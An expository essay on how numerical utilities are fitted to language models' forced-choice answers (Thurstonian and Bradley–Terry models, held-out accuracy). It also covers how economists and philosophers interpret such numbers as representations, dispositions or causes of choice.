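# Interpreting numerical utilities elicited from language models by asking them to choose

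## How a language model's choices become utility numbers

Utility elicitation is a method for describing what a large language model prefers. Researchers write short descriptions of states of the world, show the model two at a time and record which one it picks. After thousands of choices, a statistical model assigns each description a number, its utility, so that the chosen option usually has the higher number. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe a version that several later studies copy. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for example, whether it would prefer to receive $3,000 or a car. GPT-4o picked whichever option was listed first. When the amount was $10,000, it picked the money in either order, and when the amount was $1,000, it picked the car.

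Those answers put the car between $1,000 and $10,000. The fitted numbers also place cars, sums of money, a pet parrot, a national carbon tax and an asteroid impact on a single scale, which runs roughly from −3 to 3 in the fits of Mazeika and colleagues. Economists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers give different accounts of what a fitted value such as 1.5 measures, but they are all interpreting the same procedure.

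### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network passes the prompt through a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers per token into another. These intermediate lists are called activations. At the end of the prompt, the last layer produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. If "A" and "B" were the only possible tokens and the logit of "A" were higher by 2, "A" would have a probability of 88%.

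Software then draws the next token at random with those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the software uses the network's probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always picks the token with the highest score. Asking one question ten times at temperature 1 therefore gives ten draws from one distribution, and the share of "A" answers estimates the probability of "A". Mazeika and colleagues sample this way. Anyone with access to the probabilities can skip the sampling. *Social Priors* (2026) and *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) read the probabilities of the answer tokens directly.

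Logits and utilities are both scores that determine choice probabilities, but a logit is the score of a letter in one particular prompt. "A" might stand for a car in one question and an asteroid in the next. A utility is supposed to be the score of an outcome wherever it appears, so researchers can't read it directly from the output layer and have to estimate it from many answers.

Strictly speaking, a fitted utility belongs to a network together with a prompt, because the prompt can change which character the network plays. A network that has only been trained on a very large body of text continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good replies. This stage, called post-training, gives the model the default persona of a helpful AI assistant. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026)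 elicits this "Assistant" by leaving out any instruction about who is answering. A different instruction can produce quite different utilities. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians, the utilities for the simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those for the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and at 0.13 with those for the simulated Donald Trump.

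### Preferences, utility functions and scales

Decision theory starts from a preference relation, which records whether outcome x is preferred to outcome y (written x ≻ y), y is preferred to x, or the two are equally good (x ∼ y). The relation is complete if it covers every pair of outcomes. It is transitive if x ≻ y and y ≻ z always imply x ≻ z, so that preferences never form a cycle. Ties must also be transitive, so if x ∼ y and y ∼ z, then x ∼ z.

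A utility function U assigns a number to each outcome so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when x ≻ y. Such a function always exists for a finite set of outcomes with complete and transitive preferences. One way to construct it is to give each outcome the number of outcomes it is preferred to. Any other assignment that preserves the order works equally well, so if 1, 2 and 3 are correct utilities for three outcomes, 1, 2 and 1,000 are too.

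Numbers that only rank outcomes form an ordinal scale, like finishing places in a race, which don't show how far apart the runners were. On an interval scale, the differences between numbers are also meaningful, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. If utilities are ordinal, a utility of 1.5 shows only where an outcome ranks among the others. If they form an interval scale, an outcome at 1.5 is also as far above one at 0.5 as that one is above an outcome at −0.5.

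Knowing only which outcome the model prefers in each pair is enough for ordinal utilities. The fitting procedure is meant to produce interval utilities, and it gets the extra information from how often the model chooses one outcome over another.

### Collecting the choices

The first step is to write the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues used 500, including "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty, and three hours spent on an infographic about the history of mathematics. Each describes a change, but the prompt does not specify the situation beforehand. A model whose training data suggested that cancer already had a cure might give a low utility to news of a cure. Mazeika and colleagues note that, for this reason, utilities from different models are not perfectly comparable. A narrower set of outcomes avoids some of this problem. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou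 and Ackerman (2026) fitted separate utilities within each of four domains (religions, animal species, countries and political policies), with 136 to 168 outcomes in each.

The model then receives a forced-choice question. The template introduces two options that "describe observations about the state of the world", followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The outcomes are listed next as "Option A" and "Option B", and the last line requests a single letter. Questions like this collect stated preferences, because the chosen outcome doesn't actually happen. In other studies the options are tasks, and the model has to carry out the one it picks. *Social Priors* classifies these task choices as revealed preferences, and Gilg and colleagues also use them, with a pool of 6,000 tasks.

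The researchers put each pair to the model in both orders, because some models tend to pick one letter when they have no clear preference. In their main experiments, Mazeika and colleagues collect ten answers in each order and record the share of the 20 that favour x as the probability that the model chooses x over y. GPT-4o's answers about the car and the $3,000 therefore give a probability of 50%. Zhou and Ackerman count an answer that names neither option as half a vote for each.

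Under these rules, every pair that the researchers ask about receives a number, whether or not the model has anything like a view on it, so some of the apparent completeness of its preferences comes from the question format. One remedy is to let the model decline. *Social Priors* adds opting out as a choice and fixes its utility at zero. This also gives zero a meaning it otherwise lacks, because a task with a positive utility is one the model would rather do than refuse.

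Then there is the question of which pairs to ask about. With 144 scenarios it is possible to ask about all of them, and the researchers behind *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) put all 10,296 pairs to the model, with ten answers for each. But 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and 20 answers to each would take about two and a half million queries. Mazeika and colleagues get by with 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total, because they choose the pairs as they go:

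1. They begin with a random set of pairs in which each outcome meets two others, and fit a first rough set of utilities.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked, they look for those whose two utilities lie close together (the closest 10%) and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far (the lowest 20%).
3. They ask about a random batch of up to 500 of these, fit the utilities again, and return to the second step.

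Asking a question adds little information if the current fit can already predict the answer with near certainty. A chess federation that wanted to rank players quickly would likewise avoid matching grandmasters with beginners.

### Fitting the numbers

Real choices are never perfectly consistent, so the fit uses a random utility model, in which each option has a score plus some noise and the option with the higher total wins. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the version with normally distributed noise in 1927, for judgments such as which of two objects is heavier. In the Thurstonian model each outcome x has a mean utility μx and a variance σx². On every comparison the model draws a fresh value for x and a fresh value for y, independently, and x wins if its value is higher. The difference between two independent normal variables is normal as well, with mean μx − μy and variance σx²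 + σy². The probability that this difference is above zero is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84%, and Φ(2) about 98%. The number that researchers report as the utility of an outcome is its μ.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are three outcomes, A, B and C, and that the summed variance of each pair is 1, so the denominator is also 1. The model picks A over B in 84 of 100 answers. Since Φ(1.0) is 84%, A's utility must be 1.0 higher than B's. The model picks B over C in 69 of 100 answers, and Φ(0.5) is 69%, so B's utility is 0.5 higher than C's. A's utility must therefore be 1.5 higher than C's. Since Φ(1.5) is 93%, the fit predicts that the model would pick A over C in 93% of answers, although it was never asked to choose between them.

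The logistic relative of this formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(x over y) = e^(sx)/(e^(sx) + e^(sy)),

where sx and sy are the scores of x and y. It arises from the same idea with a different shape of noise, the Gumbel distribution in place of the normal, as *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) explains for a more general family of choice models. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) sets the two formulas side by side as ways of scaling human judgments of quality, distortion or loudness. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply. Odds of 84 to 16 for A over B and 69 to 31 for B over C give odds of nearly 12 to 1 for A over C, or 92%. With data like these the choice between the formulas hardly matters to the predictions.

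It matters more to the numbers themselves, and so do several conventions. The formulas contain only differences, so adding 10 to every utility changes nothing, and Zhou and Ackerman set the average to zero to pin the scale down. The unit is equally free, because doubling every μ and every σ leaves all the probabilities as they were. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* each outcome has a σ of 1, which makes the summed variance 2 and stretches every gap by a factor of 1.41. Here are four sets of utilities for the three outcomes, all from the same answers:

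| Convention | A | B | C | Predicted A over C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thurstonian, summed variance 1, C at zero | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 93% |
| Thurstonian, summed variance 1, average at zero | 0.83 | −0.17 | −0.67 | 93% |
| Thurstonian, each σ = 1, average at zero | 1.18 | −0.24 | −0.94 | 93% |
| Bradley–Terry, average at zero | 1.37 | −0.29 | −1.09 | 92% |

A utility of 1.5 is meaningful only in relation to the other outcomes in the set and the convention that fixes the scale's zero and unit.

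With hundreds of outcomes, the data always contain some disagreement, so the fitted utilities can't match all of it exactly. Suppose the researchers do ask about A and C, and A wins only 80% of the time instead of the predicted 93%. If the variances are held equal, no three utilities reproduce all three observed frequencies. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable. Here that spreads the error over all three pairs, giving about 78%, 62% and 86% where the observed frequencies were 84%, 69% and 80%.

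Mazeika and colleagues also let the variances differ, which gives the fit another way to match the choice percentages. If B has almost no noise and C's standard deviation is two and a half times A's, then means of 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C reproduce the percentages almost exactly: 84% for A over B, 69% for B over C and 80% for A over C. A's mean is then closer to B's than B's is to C's, even though A beats B more often than B beats C. This is one reason to be careful when interpreting the size of a gap. Three pairs are far too few to constrain three means and three variances. In the full experiment, 8,965 pairs have to determine 1,000 parameters, so the fit has much less freedom of this kind, though still some.

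The noise in these fits need not come from randomness in the network. Zhou and Ackerman elicit choices at temperature 0, where repeating a prompt would in principle give the same answer every time, so the noise in their fits accounts for disagreement between the two orders of the options and between different pairs. When answers are sampled, the noise also includes the randomness of sampling, and the formula treats all these sources alike.

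### What held-out accuracy checks

A fit with 1,000 adjustable numbers can look good simply because it has so many, so researchers test it on pairs left out of the fitting. The score is the percentage of these held-out pairs in which the outcome with the higher fitted utility is also the one the model picked more often. GPT-4o scored 92.0% in experiments by Mazeika and colleagues, who take high scores like this as a sign that language models have acquired value systems of their own. A simulated respondent that answered by coin flip scored 50.3%. Zhou and Ackerman held out 5% of the pairs and found an average score of 94.4% across seven newer models and four domains.

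A high score, such as 92%, can't be explained by chance and is evidence that the model's choices largely follow a single ordering. If its preferences often went in circles, or if its answers showed no pattern that carried over from one question to another, no list of numbers could accurately predict its choices on pairs left out of the fit.

But the score depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls. In the example, the fit predicts that the model will choose A over C 93% of the time. If the true frequency were 55%, the test would still count the prediction as correct, even though the utility gap of 1.5 would be badly wrong. Held-out accuracy therefore tests the order of the utilities but not the sizes of the gaps between them. It is also a fairly weak test of the order. A respondent that sorted all outcomes into six equally large classes, from terrible to excellent, and flipped a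 coin between outcomes of the same class would still produce an accuracy of about 92%, because only one pair in six falls within a class and the fit gets half of those right by luck. GPT-4o may well make much finer distinctions, but we can't tell from the accuracy figure.

Each outcome in the held-out pairs has also already appeared in other comparisons, and the question has the same wording as before, so the test provides no evidence about outcomes outside the set or other ways of asking. It also doesn't show how the model chooses. A ten-line program that looked up both options in a ranked list of the 500 outcomes and printed the letter of the higher one would score 100%. Zhou and Ackerman point out that a ranking of outcomes does not establish that the model is motivated to bring about the preferred ones.

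### Three readings of the number

Once the conventions are settled and the fit scores well on held-out pairs, the fitted utility of 1.5 from the earlier example can still be interpreted in three ways. On the representational view, the number summarises a pattern in thousands of choices, as a batting average summarises a batter's record, and is not something inside the network. On the dispositional view, it measures a stable tendency to pick this outcome over others, whatever mechanism produces that tendency. On the causal view, it estimates a graded quantity that the network computes when it reads the outcome and that helps produce the answer. This is roughly what Gilg and colleagues mean by an evaluative representation, an internal state that encodes how favourable something is to the model rather than what the thing is like.

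## The economists' view that utility only represents preference

Many economists would reject the question of what a fitted utility of 1.5 measures inside a language model. In their view, when a person chooses coffee over tea, coffee's higher utility only represents that choice and doesn't explain it. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, says that economists typically treat utilities as mere representations of preferences, while philosophers typically treat them as psychologically real. For most of the nineteenth century, however, economists used "utility" to mean something a person feels.

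### From a feeling to an index of choice

Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, used "utility" in the 1780s to mean a thing's tendency to produce pleasure or prevent pain. He thought pleasures could be compared by features such as their intensity and duration. William Stanley Jevons built an economic theory on this idea in 1871. He admitted that a unit of pleasure is hard even to conceive of, and proposed to estimate feelings from their effects, such as what people buy and how long they are willing to work. He also denied that anyone could compare the feelings of two minds. Narens and Luce (1983) note that later economists who ruled out such comparisons usually argued from similar principles. Francis Edgeworth went further than Jevons in 1881 and imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument that would continuously register how much pleasure a person was experiencing.

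Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto realised that economists could explain what consumers buy by knowing only which bundles of goods a person prefers to which, and which she finds equally good. John Hicks and Roy Allen rewrote the theory of consumer choice on that basis in 1934. A person's choice between coffee and tea, for example, depends on how much tea she would give up for slightly more coffee. If U is her utility function, that rate is the marginal utility of coffee (the extra utility per extra unit) divided by the marginal utility of tea. Replacing U with any increasing function of it multiplies both marginal utilities by the same factor, which cancels in the division. For e^U, the chain rule gives a factor of e^U. She would buy the same things under either function, so nobody could tell from her purchases which function is hers.

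In 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to derive the theory of demand from restrictions on choices alone, because preferences are no easier to observe than pleasures. His main restriction, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who buys bundle x when she could have afforded a different bundle y never buys y when she could afford x. This gave him most of the theory but not all of it. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker found a stronger condition, which also rules out cycles of three or more bundles, and proved that it has the same implications for demand as ordinal utility theory. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Researchers who fit utilities to a language model's answers do something similar with noisy data.

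Some economists still want utility to measure something people feel. Ng (1997), dissenting from the prevailing view in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, complained that the profession was strongly biased towards preference and away from happiness, and argued for favouring happiness instead.

### What the ordinal theorem proves

The mathematical core of the representational view is the representation theorem. Dean's *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization* describes such a theorem as consisting of some data, a model, and conditions on the data that are necessary and sufficient for the model to fit. The simplest example states that a utility function can represent any complete and transitive preferences over finitely many outcomes.

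Dean proves it by adding outcomes one at a time, but counting is quicker. Let N(x) be the number of outcomes that x beats.

- Suppose x ≻ y. By transitivity, x beats everything that y beats. It also beats y, and y does not beat itself. So N(x) is at least N(y) + 1.
- Suppose x ∼ y. Then x and y beat exactly the same outcomes, so N(x) = N(y).
- Completeness leaves no other case, apart from y ≻ x, which is the first case with the letters swapped.

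The preferred outcome therefore always has the higher count, so N is a utility function. Each outcome's score comes only from a list of which outcome is preferred in each pair, without reference to pleasure, desire or the brain.

Any strictly increasing transformation of N fits the same preferences, and no other function does. Dean writes that the numbers "only tell us ordering, not magnitudes". He concludes that it is worth designing a test of whether people maximise utility, but pointless to test whether a Kit Kat has twice the utility of crisps, because some of the functions that fit make this true and others make it false.

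The theorem's conditions are demanding. With ten outcomes and no ties, there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion ways to answer them. Only 3.6 million of these contain no cycle, so a respondent who answered by flipping coins would avoid cycles about once in ten million attempts. Finding a utility function that fits a model's answers to many pairs is therefore a substantial discovery about those answers.

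Dean's lecture helps identify which consistency condition to check in data from language models. Economists often state these conditions for choices from menus of every size. One condition requires that an item chosen from a large menu is also chosen from any smaller menu that includes it. Choices from two-item menus can't violate this condition, even when no utility function fits them, as when someone picks x over y, y over z and z over x. For pairwise data, the condition to check is that there are no such cycles.

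Researchers also need a way to tell a strict preference from a tie. If the theory says only that people pick one of their best options, it fits any data, because all the options could be equally good and every choice arbitrary. In the experiments on language models, researchers distinguish the two by asking each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders. GPT-4o's answers about the car and the $3,000 count as a tie.

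Economists have begun to apply these theorems to language models directly. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes that developers penalise inconsistent answers during training. The developer wouldn't need to say what the model should want, because any consistent set of answers would avoid the penalty, including answers that fit a terrible objective. One of the theorems behind the proposal guarantees, in Andrews's words, "existence, not identification", since many utility functions may fit the same finite data. The theorem applies equally whether a developer trained for consistency directly or it emerged as a by-product of learning from text, so the existence of a utility function reveals little about where the consistency came from.

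### Lotteries and the interval scale

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a stronger theorem, which is the usual reason for thinking that utilities can be more than ordinal. It concerns a chooser with preferences over lotteries, in which each outcome has a known probability. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and must also satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if x ≻ y ≻ z, some lottery between x and z is exactly as good as y. Independence requires that someone who prefers coffee to tea also prefers any lottery with a chance of coffee to the same lottery with tea in place of coffee. Given these conditions, there is a function U such that the chooser always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. This function is unique except for its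 zero and its unit, so it forms an interval scale.

The proof constructs the numbers from choices. It assigns the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The utility of any outcome x in between is the probability p at which the chooser is indifferent between x for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Suppose Ann is indifferent between $40 for certain and a fair coin flip for $100 or nothing. If U($0) is 0 and U($100) is 1, then U($40) is 0.5, so the step from nothing to $40 is as large on her scale as the step from $40 to $100.

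Equal intervals on Ann's utility scale mean that certain lotteries are equally attractive to her. They don't establish that the first $40 would please her as much as the next $60, though that could be true. Suppose that Ben enjoys every dollar equally but dislikes uncertainty, and that this leads him to make the same choices as Ann in every lottery. The theorem assigns both of them the same function, so inferring strength of feeling from it requires a further premise. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa listed this inference among common fallacies in *Games and Decisions*, their 1957 game theory textbook. They warned that U(a) − U(b) being greater than U(c) − U(d) doesn't imply that the chooser would rather move from b to a than from d to c.

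Amartya Sen and John Weymark made a version of this point against John Harsanyi, who had used von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to argue for utilitarianism. They objected that he had shown no connection between those utilities and well-being. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" has no precise quantitative meaning of its own against which to check the utilities. Greaves may be right, but this defence connects utility to well-being by settling what "well-being" means. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the numbers match a quantity inside the chooser.

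The utilities fitted to language models don't come from the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction. Mazeika and colleagues did ask their models to choose between lotteries, but the intervals of a Thurstonian scale come from how often the model picks one outcome over another. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies nothing about those frequencies.

### The causal utility fallacy

According to *Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory* (2017), students new to expected utility tend to mistake it for a causal theory. They see from the lottery theorem that the utility of a coin flip for $100 is half of U($100) plus half of U($0), and conclude that the agent likes the gamble because of the utilities of the prizes.

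In the construction above, the researcher obtained U($40) by finding out which gambles Ann accepts, so using U($40) to explain why she accepts them explains the data by a summary of the same data. Luce and Raiffa also list this as a fallacy, and Ken Binmore, a game theorist who defends revealed preference, named it the causal utility fallacy in *Rational Decisions* (2009). He holds that x has the higher utility because the chooser prefers it, not the other way round. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that if utility is defined in von Neumann's way, anyone who always chooses a most preferred option will maximise expected utility. Because this follows from the definition, it can't be evidence that the chooser performs some inner calculation.

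Utilities that only represent preferences can still predict choices. A researcher can work out Ann's utilities from her answers about a few gambles and use them to predict her choices among thousands of others. Utilities fitted to a language model's choices likewise predict its choices on held-out pairs, whatever mechanism produces those choices.

Critics reply that this view leaves economists unable to explain choices. If preferring coffee just means choosing it, then "she chose coffee because she preferred it" means only that she chose coffee because she chose it. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) answers that this objection and the related demand for causes both assume too narrow an idea of explanation. On the unificationist account, a theory explains by bringing many separate facts under a few patterns, and a single ranking that covers thousands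 of a model's answers does this very well. Vredenburgh does not claim that this kind of explanation identifies causes, so it may not satisfy a reader who wants to know what made the model answer "A".

### Acting as if

Economists who deny that utility causes anything still say that people maximise it. Milton Friedman and L. J. Savage explained how in 1948 with the example of an expert billiard player. One can predict his shots very well by supposing that he solves the equations of motion before each stroke, though nobody believes that he does. A theory of where the balls will go only needs him to play as if he did. In the same way, people choose among risks as if they calculated expected utilities.

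Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (2023) says that an individual whose preferences are represented by a function u acts "as if she maximizes the function u". It adds that this definition places no limits on what she prefers. Someone who always picks the option that causes her the most pain is rational in this sense, and her utility function assigns that option the highest value. So a high utility doesn't indicate that an outcome is good for the chooser.

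Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer drew the most uncompromising conclusion in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They were responding to neuroeconomists, who look for the causes of choice in the brain and hoped to use their findings to correct economic models. Gul and Pesendorfer replied that economic models do not describe the brain, so facts about the brain can neither confirm nor refute them. A model in which consumers maximise u predicts only what consumers will choose, and it fails only if they choose something else.

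### Three claims under one name

The phrase "revealed preference theory" can refer to a research programme, a claim about evidence or a claim about what preferences are, and these are easy to confuse.

Samuelson, Houthakker and Afriat developed methods for building utility functions from recorded choices and extending them to unrecorded ones. The experiments on language models continue this research programme. Its methods are compatible with almost any view of minds.

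The claim about evidence is that economists should consult only choices and ignore brain scans and what people say about their motives. Applied to a language model, it would mean that researchers should ignore the activations. None of the theorems supports this restriction, because they show what follows from choice data, not whether other data would be useful.

The claim about what preferences are is the most contested. It holds that preferring x to y is just choosing x over y, or being disposed to. If this is correct, it also supports the claim about evidence, because a brain scan would have no hidden state to detect.

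Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives a modern defence of this last claim without the behaviourists' hostility to talk of minds. She argues that preferences in decision theory are best understood as convenient re-descriptions of choice behaviour, because the theory can then treat the causes of choice as a black box. People sometimes deliberate at length and sometimes act from habit or impulse. Researchers have also applied decision theory successfully to rats, pigeons and monkeys, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. If a preference had to be a particular type of mental state, the theory would apply only to choosers with states of that type, whereas on the behavioural interpretation it applies to anything that responds consistently to what it registers about its options. Thoma doesn't discuss language models here, but they fit this description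 well.

Her other argument is about how finely the theory has to describe outcomes. A woman who drinks coffee most mornings may skip it when she is running late, or when there wouldn't be enough left for her flatmate. To make her choices consistent, the theorist has to attribute to her a preference for coffee in the morning when she is not late and there is enough left over. Everyday explanations mention simpler attitudes, such as wanting some coffee. Thoma finds it implausible that people have a separate attitude to each finely described outcome, and concludes that the preferences in the theory are only the theorist's way of keeping track of choices. Her opponents can answer that a mental state need not be conscious, or even a single thing, to count as a preference in the theory.

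### The objection from beliefs

The main objection to identifying preference with choice is that a choice depends on what the chooser believes as well as what she wants. Someone who drinks from a mug of cold tea, thinking it is coffee, hasn't revealed a preference for cold tea, and an observer who inferred that she had would predict her next choice wrongly. Different combinations of belief and desire can also produce the same action, so an observer can't identify the combination from the action alone. Similarly, a language model might give low utility to news of a cancer cure, and this could reflect either what it believes or what it wants.

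Thoma (2021), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of this, namely that the economist has to take the chooser's beliefs into account when describing the options. She requires the description to fit what the chooser believes about each option and to include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the choice. Once the options are described this way, she argues, preference can still be choice between them, and the economist need not say anything about motives. In the mug example, the woman chose what she took to be coffee.

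Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, objected that replies of this kind bring back the psychological concepts that revealed preference was meant to remove. This would not matter much if they brought back only beliefs.

But the second requirement also seems to bring back motives. Wolfgang Schwarz raises a similar difficulty, using the example of a person who picks an apple over a banana. We can't conclude that she prefers having apples, since she might be leaving the banana for a guest. To describe her options correctly, we have to know what she wanted.

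GPT-4o's answers about the car and the $3,000 depended on which option came first, so Thoma's second requirement would make "the car, listed first" and "the car, listed second" different options with different utilities. If a researcher applies this rule without limit, even cycles disappear. A model that picks x over y, y over z and z over x is consistent if x offered with y and x offered with z count as separate outcomes. Every set of answers then has a utility function, so finding one is no longer a discovery. Mazeika and colleagues avoid this by averaging over the two positions, which treats position as irrelevant to what the model prefers. That is sensible, but the obvious reason for it is that position doesn't matter to the model, and this is a judgement about motives. The representational view can allow such judgements in the background, but then it no longer works from choices alone.

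### What the view permits one to say about a language model

Someone with the representational view can accept nearly all the results of utility elicitation. She can say that GPT-4o's answers largely follow one ordering, that the model answers as if it maximised the fitted function, and that the function will probably predict its answers to further questions of the same kind. She can compare the orderings of two models, or of one model under two instructions. Andrews recommends fixing one persona for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should be consistent. Someone with the representational view would agree that each role gets its own function.

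She can use the gap of 1.5, together with the variances, only to predict how often GPT-4o will choose one outcome over the other. She can't say that the model picked the $10,000 because the money had a higher utility than the car, or treat the gap as a strength of desire. The model's answers come even less close to establishing that it would enjoy an outcome or be better off with it.

The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* observes that people have preferences about things no one offers them, such as whether a hurricane strikes Puerto Rico. Many of the 500 outcomes are like this. An economist of Samuelson's school would regard a model's replies about them as survey answers, and would want to see the model give something up before calling them revealed preferences. Experiments in which the model must carry out the task it picks come closer to meeting that standard.

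An economist who holds this view need not deny that the network contains a graded value. If researchers found an internal signal that rises with how favourable an outcome is, and altering it changed the model's answer, she could accept that the signal is a cause of the model's choices. She would deny only that the fitted number had been a measurement of that signal all along. Okasha argues that the mentalistic interpretation is preferable for describing how an agent actually behaves, and that the behavioural one is indispensable only for saying how an agent ought to choose. This counts somewhat against her view, because researchers who elicit utilities from language models are mostly trying to describe them.

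## The view that utility causes choice, and the view that preferences are dispositions

When Ann picks coffee over tea, most philosophers would say that her preference for coffee causes her choice. Their position is mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states of the chooser, which an observer infers from her choices.

Some mentalists claim only that Ann has a real preference for coffee, which helps cause her choice. Others also claim that coffee and tea each have an amount of value for her, that coffee has more, and that she chooses by comparing the two amounts. Only this stronger claim would make a fitted utility of 1.5 an estimate of something inside a language model. The philosophical arguments mostly support the weaker claim, and some of the best evidence for the stronger one comes from studies of monkeys.

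### The comparison with electrons

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences are real in the way electrons are. Nobody sees an electron directly. Physicists see the trail of droplets that one leaves in a cloud chamber, and they believe in electrons because their best theory of matter needs them. Economists see only choices, but their best theories of choice contain preferences, utilities and beliefs. The argument has three premises:

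1. The best theories of economic decision-making are committed to relations or functions that play the role of preferences or beliefs.
2. In any normal science, researchers should treat whatever their best theories are committed to as real, at least provisionally, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

It follows that economists should treat preferences and beliefs as real, at least provisionally.

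Dietrich and List use "committed" in a technical sense. In logic, a theory's models are the structures that satisfy its sentences. A theory is committed to whatever appears in all of its models, excluding those too far-fetched to be what anyone had in mind. Arithmetic is committed to numbers because every model of it contains something with the structure of the natural numbers. Likewise, every model of consumer theory contains something that plays the part of a preference ordering.

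Given that definition, the first premise is hard to deny, and few economists would want to deny the third. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second premise, which Dietrich and List defend as ordinary scientific practice. They argue that once a theory is well established, someone who still asks whether its electrons "really" exist is either asking an unnecessary question or doubting the theory itself. They think an economist who relies on a theory of preferences but calls those preferences a convenient fiction is in the same position.

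One reply comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that scientists can accept a theory because it gets the observable facts right, without believing what it says about unobservable things. But a critic of the second premise doesn't need to go that far, because physicists don't treat everything in their theories alike. Physicists constantly refer to centres of mass in mechanics, but a ring's centre of mass lies in the empty space in the middle, and no physicist expects to find an object there. The centre of mass summarizes where the matter is. An economist could say that utility is a summary too, real enough to satisfy the second premise but not an extra part of the chooser. The argument doesn't settle whether utilities are more like electrons or more like centres of mass.

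Another reply is that the real thing behind a preference ordering need not be mental. Dietrich and List answer that a mental state is at least partly a state with a certain role, such as representing the world to an agent, as beliefs do, or motivating its actions, as preferences do. Functionalists hold that having the right role is all it takes to be a mental state, but Dietrich and List need only the weaker claim that having the role is evidence of being one.

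Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish that preferences come in amounts. A theory is committed only to what all its admissible models share, and the utility functions that fit an ordinal theory of choice share only their ordering of the options. Dietrich and List seem content with this. They mention that a von Neumann–Morgenstern function leaves open whether an agent's utility in one situation is twice its utility in another, and say that this doesn't matter much. For GPT-4o, their argument would support the claim that the model really prefers $10,000 to the car. It would support the claim that there is a real distance between the two utilities only if a theory that includes distances, such as the Thurstonian model, were the best theory of GPT-4o's choices.

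### Preferences as evaluations

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, holds more specifically that a preference is a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is total because it takes in everything the chooser considers relevant, including duties, other people's interests and minor matters such as the quality of the coffee. It is subjective because it is her own judgement, and comparative because it ranks one option above another without measuring how good either is.

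Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, rejects two definitions of preference that he finds in Amartya Sen's work, one based on expected advantage and the other on choice. A father who gives his daughter the last slice of cake may prefer that she has it, though he would be better off eating it himself. The woman who drank cold tea by mistake chose something she didn't prefer. Hausman's explanation is that preferences cause choices only together with beliefs.

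According to Dietrich and List, Hausman thinks the comparison with electrons is misplaced because preferences are as familiar as tables and chairs. People have always explained each other's behaviour by beliefs and desires, and economists use preferences in almost the same way. Dietrich and List reply that anyone who doubts the mental states in economics will doubt the everyday ones too, so an argument from scientific practice is still necessary. Their position is the stronger one for language models, because people have had little time to become familiar with the desires of GPT-4o, if it has any. A case for its preferences therefore has to rest on how well they explain its behaviour.

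Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, argues that economists can use the concept of preference without defining it, and that Hausman has only supplied a useful model of the theory. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends his account against Angner, Guala and Thoma, and maintains that revealed preference theory is completely untenable.

On Hausman's account, preferences cause choices, but they don't have to come in amounts. Ann can judge that coffee is better than tea without attaching a quantity to either. So someone could believe that a language model's preferences cause its answers and still think that its utilities only represent how it ranks the options.

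### Many psychologies fit the same choices

Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that consistent choices are not themselves evidence of an inner utility function. The representation theorems prove that someone with suitable preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility, but they don't show that she does maximise it.

Their other example uses Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty. Suppose Holmes maximises expected utility. If he acquired Moriarty's beliefs and desires but kept all his old preferences between options, the theorem would assign him the same utilities as before, though these would no longer describe what he believes or wants. In a simpler case, two programs make identical choices although their stored numbers run in opposite directions. One assigns three outcomes the values 3, 2 and 1 and picks the higher value, while the other assigns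 them the penalties 1, 2 and 3 and picks the lower penalty.

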